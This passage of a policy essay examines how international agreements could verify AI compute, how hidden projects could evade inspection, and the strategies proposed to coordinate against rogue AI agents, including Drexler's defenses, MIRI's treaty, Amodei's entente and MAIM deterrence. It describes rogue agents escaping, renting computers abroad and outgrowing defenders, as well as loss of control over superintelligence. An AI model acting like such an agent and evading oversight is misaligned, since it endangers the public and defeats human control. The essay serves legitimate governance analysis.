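The simplest ways to monitor known data centers are the closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart say that if governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Whistleblower programs and interviews also need little new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

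Inspectors need to know what chips are doing as well as how many there are. The owner of a data center could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched and the logged jobs accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little time would be left for a forbidden training run. Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification tools, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is testing this kind of rerun on one rack of chips. The startup Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded red team attacks the methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

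Inspectors could also measure electricity use, which reveals less about a company's work than its code does. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated an upper limit on how much computing a cheating owner could hide from these readings. For one type of Nvidia chip, the limit was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the readings alone ruled out very little. The limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also repeat the declared work and the owner was under the tightest restrictions. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that would still leave room for about 590 chips' worth of secret work.

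Other research looks at the electric current a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from one newer Nvidia chip, with training episodes hidden among ordinary responses to users' requests. A method that works on one chip would still have to work in a data center with thousands.

Cryptography offers stronger evidence but requires much more computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing the answer normally. Inspectors could limit the extra work by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers. If a proof takes 80 times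 as much work as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds about 8% to the total. A company that secretly used a different model for 1% of a million answers would face about ten demands that it couldn't meet. But the proofs don't show what else the company's chips are doing.

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras and visits | Could begin now, if governments admit inspectors |
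| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could begin soon, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| Repeating declared work | Small pilots |
| Power and current sensors | Experiments; power readings alone rule out little |
| Cryptographic proofs | A working prototype, too expensive for every answer |
| Security features inside AI chips | Some exist, but they need more research and probably new chips |

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the chips need more work partly because the protected mode on the Nvidia chips it reviewed could keep a job secret on only one chip, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of everything that passes between a data center and the outside world, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. It does not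 cover how to find undeclared computers.

Checking that chips run only approved models is probably easier than checking that a training run follows the rules. As a simple way to do this, Scher and Thiergart suggest giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside, so the chips could send out text but not take part efficiently in a large training run. However, this would suit an agreement to stop training better than one that allows some training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into checks of this kind, because states may want to allow some training.

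In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo. In November Shih, Song and other researchers from the US, China and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses ways for the two countries to check shared commitments. They say the methods need more research and testing. The tools have not kept up with the growing interest in them. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch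 off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and better tools would let them switch the chips back on.

### What a hidden project could evade

These checks apply only to computers that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider hidden sites the weakest point in any agreement. They measure a site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. Satellites can usually spot a site of 10,000 chips, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and unusually large cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

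How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The amount of computing a site can do is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed in use × time

A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of it, performs about 10²¹ operations a month. Proposed international agreements would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

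| Chips at the site | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost impossible from outside | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Hard | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually possible, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 10 months |

Inspectors could therefore enforce the highest limit fairly well, since only an enormous site could break it in a reasonable time. They would find the lowest limit much harder to enforce, because a site that looks like a supermarket could break it in a month. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous model, so governments would have to lower their limits over time, and each reduction would mean that smaller sites could break them. Several small sites could also train one model together.

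Counting chips gives the defenders the kind of upper bound Drexler wants, but the bound is still too high to be useful. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That many chips could reach even the highest limit in about a month.

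The limit would tighten if governments tracked every new chip from the factory. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print them. A hidden project would then have to rely on chips it already had, which would fall further behind each year.

Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a site with 200 employees has an 87% chance of exposure that year and one with 20 has an 18% chance. AI services could reduce the number of employees a project needs, and a rogue agent running on stolen or rented computers might have none. Defenders would then have to look for outside activity, such as buying motors or ordering DNA.

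## Coordination needed to keep rogue agents out

Inspectors can count chips or scan missiles only where somebody lets them in. How many governments and companies would have to cooperate depends on which of three goals they are trying to achieve:

- Prevention: nobody builds a rogue agent.
- Early capture: a few people do, and defenders stop each agent before it grows.
- Containment: many rogue agents exist, but defenses keep them from doing great harm.

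Prevention needs the most coordination, because one exception can defeat it. Every country with enough computers has to take part, and so does every company and criminal group in those countries. Early capture allows for some failures, but defenders must be able to act quickly wherever an agent turns up. If an agent rents computers in Brazil, banks in Singapore and buys motors in Poland, officials in all three countries may have to share records within days.

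Containment doesn't require AI developers to agree to anything, but defenders have to pool their resources and avoid fighting one another. Containment is the goal in Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute, where he argues that a well-defended world could coexist with superintelligent-level agents whose values differ from ours.

### A hundred developers

Suppose that N developers can build a rogue agent, and each has a probability p of releasing one in any given year, by accident or on purpose. If the developers act independently, the chance of at least one release in T years is

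1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

With a yearly risk of 1% per developer, the results are:

| Developers | Chance of at least one release in a year | Chance in ten years | Average number of releases in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 63% | 1 |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.99% | 10 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Practically certain | 100 |

If regulators persuade 100 developers to halve their risk, the chance of at least one release in ten years falls only to 99.3%, but the average number of releases falls from ten to five. That makes the defenders' work much easier. If they have a 90% chance of catching each agent early, their chance of catching every agent early rises from 35% with ten agents to 59% with five.

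To have a 95% chance of no releases in ten years, each of the 100 developers would have to cut its yearly risk to about 1 in 20,000. Regulation that falls far short of this standard can still be worth having if defenders can deal with the agents that get out.

Real developers aren't independent. If most of them build on the same few foundation models, one fault could cause many of them to release rogue agents in the same month. Quiet years would then be more common, but a bad year could overwhelm the defenders. The number of developers would also grow as AI became cheaper, unless someone limited access to the models or the chips.

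### Why defense doesn't make coordination unnecessary

AI services can build agents, so a company selling AI development services would have to refuse some orders, but the refused customers could go to a less careful competitor. DNA suppliers that screen orders have the same problem. One reviewer of Drexler's report hoped that publicly available services wouldn't be general enough for ordinary people to assemble into a dangerous agent. That looks less likely now that a short script can turn a general model into an agent.

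A rogue agent could also use an undefended region as a base. If a country kept no record of who bought motors or computers, defenders elsewhere could not reliably estimate the most an agent there could build. Suppose again that defense takes ten times as many resources as attack. Defenders who devote 20% of the world's resources to defense can then hold off an agent that controls up to 2%. If the unmonitored country had 5% of the world's resources, the defense would fail once the agent controlled more than two fifths of that country's resources.

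Defenders could track a country's imports, watch it by satellite, or offer to protect it for free. A poor country might welcome help with computer security and disease monitoring, but a powerful country that distrusted the defenders might refuse. The defenders would then risk a war if they forced their way in.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. No government could get rid of all the glass, metal and batteries, and a few people would destroy cities.

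Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", where states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes and the world can't reliably solve global problems. People in this condition also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

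A superintelligent agent that anyone could build at home might be such a black ball. Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because one person may be enough to cause it. In the example with 100 developers, halving each developer's risk reduced the chance of at least one release by even less.

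Bostrom sees only two general remedies. One is extremely effective preventive policing. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of world output if it cost $140 per person per year. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to keep states from racing or striking first, and to deal with states that won't police their own people. Under such a system, a country that refused to do this policing because its constitution protected privacy would resemble a failed state that harbors pirates.

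Bostrom warns that either remedy could entrench a tyranny, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits would be worth that risk. But he doubts that governments can safely wait until a danger is obvious. The superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them but achieved only limited disarmament.

Drexler's impartial security services would also watch people who had done nothing wrong and step in before they caused harm. How intrusive this would be depends on how much damage one person could do. If a city's defenses can stop 5,000 drones, the services can ignore someone who has parts for ten. If anyone with a window and a battery could destroy the city, the services would have to watch everyone, using something like the freedom tag.

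Bostrom accepts that protective technology can end a vulnerability but doubts that it always can, because destruction may keep its advantage over defense however far technology advances. Drexler's milder policing is therefore an option only against attacks that have an affordable defense.

Drexler's services would also need substantial global governance, at least for security. Bostrom notes that his hypothesis is compatible with a single dominant superpower providing this governance by imposing its will in an emergency. Drexler hopes that rivals will agree on it, which would take longer but give them less reason to attack whoever was building the system.

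### When one country pulls ahead

A viewer of Drexler's 2018 talk posted four objections online. The most serious was that AI development may be uneven. Drexler had argued that trying to take over the world would be a bad plan because other countries would have powerful AI too. The viewer imagined that the United States invents a much better AI chip, keeps it secret, and reaches superintelligence first. Even if the software leaks, nobody else has the hardware to run it, so China couldn't stop American leaders if they decided to risk a takeover.

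Drexler accepts that automated research could open wide gaps between competitors. His best reply, in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, is that the leader couldn't be sure of its lead. It wouldn't know how fast AI would advance, what weapons its rivals might develop or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. If it did become confident of winning, a rival might see this as a threat to its existence and strike first.

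This reply gives a cautious government a good reason to hold back, but it may not restrain a reckless one. It also relies on the fear of a preemptive attack, which is one of the dangers Drexler wants to remove. (Hendrycks and colleagues would make that fear a policy, in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.)

Uneven development matters even if the leading country does not want to conquer anyone. An agent that escaped there might meet equally capable defenses at home and almost none abroad. The leader could reduce this danger by exporting defensive products, such as a proven operating system or a DNA screening service, without exporting the AI that developed them.

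The reader also worried that AI advisers might tell every government that whoever attacked first was certain to win. Bostrom calls a similar case a "safe first strike". Drexler doesn't rule this out. When asked in 2018 whether a state could take over the world with services alone, he answered "Maybe so", and added that it would obviously be very risky. If a first strike were safe, deterrence would fail, and states would have to agree on limits before anyone could carry one out.

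Another objection was that aggression is hard to define, so governments wouldn't know what to punish. Physical limits agreed in advance, such as a maximum size for missiles, would settle many cases without anyone having to judge intentions. They would help less with propaganda or economic pressure.

Finally, the reader feared that a few people with the highest level of access to AI would become immortal rulers whom nobody could overthrow. Drexler hopes that AI will create enough wealth to satisfy nearly everyone, from billionaires to the rural poor in Africa. That wealth might make people less likely to oppose the arrangement, but it wouldn't give them a way to remove their rulers. Dividing control among several institutions would help more, if those institutions stayed independent.

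The reader concluded that the only good option might be not to develop strong AI at all. The reviewer who had hopes for limited public services was more optimistic, about 50% confident that Drexler's model plus ordinary vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe. But this reviewer thought one of the weakest parts of the argument was its assumption that fairly responsible organizations would have powerful services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI.

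### Banning agents and keeping tools

Some advocates of prevention would ban dangerous agents while keeping useful AI tools. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, so it isn't AGI. Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building full AGI, at least until people know how to control it, and to prevent superintelligence by setting a hard limit on computing power.

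He proposes initial limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model, more than anyone had used when he wrote, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Chips could enforce these limits by working only with a license that the authorities renewed regularly. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even without proof that the developers had been careless. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Regulators would also license the most capable systems and require the strongest proof of safety before development began.

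Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence, because great powers have rarely been stopped from developing technology they badly want. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he argues that rivals would have reason to attack any project that came close, because the AI would threaten them even if its owners could control it, and would threaten everybody if they couldn't. An agreement between the two countries would then reassure each that the other was keeping to its decision.

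Aguirre agrees with Drexler on many points. In *Engineering the future*, he recommends combining many limited AI components into systems that people can monitor, much like Drexler's open agencies. He also wants the US government to run an Apollo-style program for trustworthy AI, including AI tools that rewrite existing software so that people can prove it secure.

Aguirre and Drexler differ over how powerful tools can safely become. Aguirre says tools are probably manageable as long as they stay about as capable as the best systems of early 2025, but Drexler's defenses depend on services far more capable than that. A limit on computing would also apply to services and agents alike. A narrow service for designing vaccines might stay below the limit, while a general service that could design almost any defense might exceed it. Aguirre suspects that a very general and capable system would be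 hard to keep from becoming autonomous, so he has less reason than Drexler to exempt one from the limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, has drafted a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

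The limit of 10²⁴ operations is low enough to rule out a new model like DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much computing. But the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft would therefore also ban research on better training methods. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could keep track of it.

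The United States and China would lead the coalition and press other countries to join. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, they would disrupt the project in other ways. The halt could last for decades.

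MIRI's team rejects a strategy of relying on defensive technology. They argue that AI will probably make some attacks cheap and nearly impossible to stop, and that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defense eventually wins. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapons nobody has imagined. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

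This is a strong argument against waiting for an attack and trying to block it, but a weaker one against controlling what attackers can buy, which is also how the draft agreement works. MIRI's plan would control AI chips, while Drexler's defenders would also have to watch motors, DNA and anything else on the red team's list. Chips are much easier to track because few companies make them. But if a hidden project succeeded, a world that had relied on the ban alone would have few ways to contain the resulting agent.

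The two approaches could support each other for a time. A ban could give people years to install clean air systems and secure software, most of which don't require superintelligence. The draft agreement would also allow application-specific AI. But it would stop the automated AI research that Drexler expects to produce superintelligent-level services, so defenders would lack the most powerful tools in his plan.

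### Coordination in late 2026

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AI researcher David Dalrymple argued that global coordination around safe AI use was no longer plausible. He hoped instead that well-intentioned AI systems would form defensive coalitions.

Since then the United States and China have at least started talking about AI. After a summit in September, the US government announced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but didn't give details. China said in its own account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but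 Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

The incident channel could help capture rogue agents early. If a Chinese company lost control of an agent that then began renting American computers, a prompt warning could save several days. But the company would first have to tell its government, which would then have to admit the accident to a rival. The guardrails might someday help with prevention, but neither country has announced a limit on training or agreed to inspections.

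The US government has more control over new models than its official policy suggests. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it states that it does not create a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

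This control mainly helps with prevention, because officials can stop an American company from releasing a model that would make an effective rogue agent. It doesn't cover models that foreign companies release for anyone to download. A check just before release would come too late if an agent escaped while its developer was still testing it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models also made containment harder for a while, because Project Glasswing's partners lost a repair tool.

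Three major bills in Congress would strengthen federal control of advanced AI, but none had become law by December 4, 2026, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

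The third bill, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would help most with early capture, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a dangerous agent before it escaped. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, which resembles part of Aguirre's plan. The government could limit how fast AI capabilities grew, which would give defenders more time to prepare. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

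None of the three bills would itself build the defenses needed for containment. The White House's new DNA screening policy comes closer, though it leaves a gap for private buyers.

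## Turning a temporary lead into shared security

Because of the security dilemma, a government that began building these defenses would probably alarm its rivals. A rival that expected the defenses to be ready in a year would have a year to catch up, steal the technology or attack. Drexler's argument assumes that nobody powerful will oppose the preparations, and this premise depends on politics more than any of his others.

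The leader could try to prevent opposition by offering to share its security. The United States made such an offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. He also wanted the authority to lead the world in atomic research, including research on explosives, so that it could recognize misuse (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Drexler's red teams need to understand weapons for much the same reason.

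The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the authority was working and countries had agreed on punishments for violators. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws.

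The American plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have seen the results and then left, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research progress and of its uranium supply. The plan asked the Soviets to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

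The Soviets also had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for an American attack. Several American generals favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

Better terms might not have changed the result. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb. The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

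Many American officials had little interest in sharing control either, because they expected to stay ahead for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, and surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

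### What has changed since 1946

A country with a lead in AI could easily repeat Baruch's mistake. If it offered to share its security services only after a rival revealed where all its AI chips are, the rival would have to give it a list of data centers to bomb. The leader would also have less time to negotiate than the United States did. The American nuclear lead lasted four years, while a lead in AI may last only months, and the UN commission took six months just to vote on Baruch's proposals.

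However, a leader in defensive AI would have something better to offer. Baruch told the commission that no adequate defense against atomic bombs existed, so the United States could offer little protection beyond a promise that everyone would give them up. An AI leader could start by giving its rivals proven software or DNA screening, which would protect them without requiring them to reveal anything. It could ask for inspections later, when it was ready to accept the same ones itself.

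Zaidi and Dafoe list several other differences, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies develop most AI, and AI projects are harder to detect than nuclear tests. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but nobody has found a similar point at which more AI stops being useful. But Zaidi and Dafoe consider today's great powers less opposed to one another than the United States and the Soviet Union were.

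They also doubt that better negotiators could have saved the Baruch Plan. Military equality between the two countries is one of the changes they suggest might have saved it, because it would have made an even bargain easier to find. If they are right, a large lead may make agreement harder, even if the leader sincerely wants to share.

### Amodei's entente

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in which democracies build a lead and then bargain from strength. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep key technology from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and would eventually do better by accepting the same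 terms.

Baruch offered to give up the American bomb, but Amodei's coalition would keep its military superiority. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* cites this phrase as one that would give China and Russia good reason to worry about their security.

Suppose China expects the coalition to become unbeatable in two years. It could accept the coalition's terms, try to catch up, or attack the Taiwanese factories that make the coalition's chips. Generous terms would make accepting more attractive, but once China could no longer resist the coalition, those terms would depend on the coalition's goodwill. China might therefore want irrevocable guarantees, which the strategy as Amodei describes it doesn't provide.

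The physicist Max Tegmark made a different objection to the strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that the coalition would be racing to build something nobody knows how to control, so the machines would be the only winners. He therefore thinks the strategy is bad for American security, whatever one thinks of China.

Tegmark's objection is weaker if the coalition gets its lead from bounded AI services instead of a unified agent. But this wouldn't reassure China, which would have at least as much to fear from a powerful AI controlled by the coalition as from an uncontrolled one.

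*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle the power that AI will bring. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the essay as entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. But the warning complicates the case for the entente, because its own governments are among the systems that would have to handle this power.

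### Drexler's late pivot

Drexler thinks governments should prepare to cooperate because none of them can be confident of winning. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he considers it unrealistic to ask them to stop competing now, so they would keep competing while they planned a late pivot to verified defense. They would make the pivot when the risks became hard to ignore but before a crisis.

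In his sketch of how this could happen, researchers study how AI could help build and verify defenses, and experts from rival countries discuss the results unofficially. As AI advances, governments become less sure that they can protect themselves by competing and turn to the plans the experts have prepared. Each side then changes its forces in steps the other can check.

The armed forces and weapons companies would have less reason to resist than they do under ordinary disarmament. A company that made attack drones could make interceptors instead, and intelligence agencies could help with verification. Many of the factories the defenders needed would also already exist because of the earlier competition.

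The timing is more difficult, because governments would have to pivot after AI could build the defenses but before anyone became confident of winning without them. Suppose one country concludes in March that it can defeat its rival, and the factories for a verified defense won't be ready until June. It may see no reason to wait, and a rival that learns of this may attack first. Drexler suggests that a nuclear state that thought it was losing might explode a weapon high in the atmosphere off its rival's coast, to destroy data centers without directly killing anyone.

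The Americans who expected a long atomic monopoly were wrong, which supports Drexler's claim that such races are hard to predict. But the difficulty of predicting Soviet progress didn't make them more willing to share control, because they underestimated it.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler considers what to do if only one side sees the value of a pivot. That side could press the other to accept an agreement that benefits both. The pressure would have to overcome ignorance of what AI makes possible, military institutions organized around winning, and fear of cheating.

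Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A rival may doubt that anyone would carry out a threat such as "If you build another data center, we will bomb it." A warning such as "If we both keep racing, neither of us will know whether we can survive a war next year" describes a danger that doesn't depend on anyone's promise, and some of the rival's own analysts may already agree with it.

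If a rival understood that mutual security was possible and still refused it, Drexler would see this as a possible sign of hostile intent, and the other side would naturally arm itself further. But a rival might refuse simply because it distrusted the inspectors. Stalin wanted no foreign inspectors in his country, partly because they might have helped the Americans plan an attack. Pressure on a government with that fear could look a lot like Eliot's ultimatum.

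### Whether cooperation would last

Drexler summarizes the choice between two powers in a table. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler rates cooperation almost as highly as victory because he expects AI to make both countries so rich that taking the other's share would add little. The question marks mean that neither country can tell whether it will win or be destroyed if both seek domination. He argues that governments end up both seeking domination because they think mutual security is technically impossible and they won't accept defeat.

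The numbers don't quite support his claim that well-informed, rational states that trusted each other would cooperate. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A is certain to lose 100 by cooperating but has a chance to win by seeking domination too. So A does better by seeking domination whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both than if they had cooperated.

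Strong defenses would change the numbers, because a country that tried to dominate a well-defended neighbor would probably fail. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in the attacker's own destruction. The attempt is worth more than cooperation only if

100p − 100(1 − p) > 95

which means that p must be above 97.5%. If the attacker values cooperation at only 60, p must still be above 80%. Even mediocre defenses could therefore keep the peace between governments that calculate in this way and judge their chances correctly.

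But the countries wouldn't have these defenses when they began to cooperate, and a country that gave up its weapons too early could lose everything. The two sides would therefore need to move in small steps, each leaving both able to defend themselves if the other stopped. Baruch also proposed to move in stages, but the early ones would have required the Soviet Union to give up much more than the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe add that rivals may disagree about how much each step is worth, so it can be hard to design a sequence that both consider fair.

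Secret cheating is another danger. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that bans biological weapons and then ran a secret weapons program that employed roughly 40,000 people. Western intelligence agencies learned its true size only when defectors revealed it. An AI-run program might have far fewer employees who could defect.

### Whether winning would be worth it

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the winner of a race to superintelligence probably wouldn't get what it wanted, contrary to the assumption in Drexler's table. If superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, rivals have reason to attack a project that is close to success. If the project survives, its developers may lose control of an AI that can defeat any army. If they keep control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country, and a coup would be much easier.

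Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem. If rivals can spy on the project, they can steal its results and keep up. If they can't, they may be more tempted to attack it.

The paper therefore describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. It illustrates this with invented payoffs: each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. It does better by holding back if

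10q > 2q + 1(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 1/9, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, inspections wouldn't have to be very reliable.

A small change turns Drexler's table into a trust dilemma as well. Suppose a country that wins the race has a probability x of losing control of its AI and ending up at −100. Winning is then worth 100 − 200x on average, which is less than 95 if x is above 2.5%. A government that believed x was that high would prefer to cooperate with a cooperative rival but would still want to race against one that was racing.

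Fear of losing control might not be enough to stop a government from building a superintelligence, however. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers losing control and China building one equally bad. A government that thought only of its own survival would go ahead unless inspections brought the 20% below 10%.

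This creates a problem for Drexler, because making AI safer would weaken one of the best reasons not to race, while the dangers of war and of a coup would remain. If bounded services reduced the chance of losing control to 1%, the United States would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 1%.

Services would also be harder to cover in an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that inspectors should be able to recognize a superintelligence project, because it would need huge data centers and would probably be separate from most civilian AI. It also argues that arms control probably would not work for AI in general, because the same systems have both civilian and military uses. Drexler's services would be spread throughout the economy, so they seem closer to AI in general than to a superintelligence project.

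### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states should deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a policy they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state might start by spying on a project, then disrupt it secretly, then openly launch cyberattacks on it. It would bomb the data centers only as a last resort.

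For this to work, each country's AI projects have to remain vulnerable. The paper compares this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles. Drexler wants to keep the peace in nearly the opposite way, by building so many verified defenses that attack becomes pointless.

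The two strategies could conflict well before anyone finished the defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state's AIs were developing the next generation of AI entirely by themselves. But Drexler expects automated AI research to produce the services his defenders need. A country that pursued his plan alone could therefore become a target, even if it intended to build only defenses.

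Critics have also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. One argued that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time needed at months or years. Others pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still slow the project, because its owners would have to spend money on protection, and that a country that rejected all talks would reveal its intentions.

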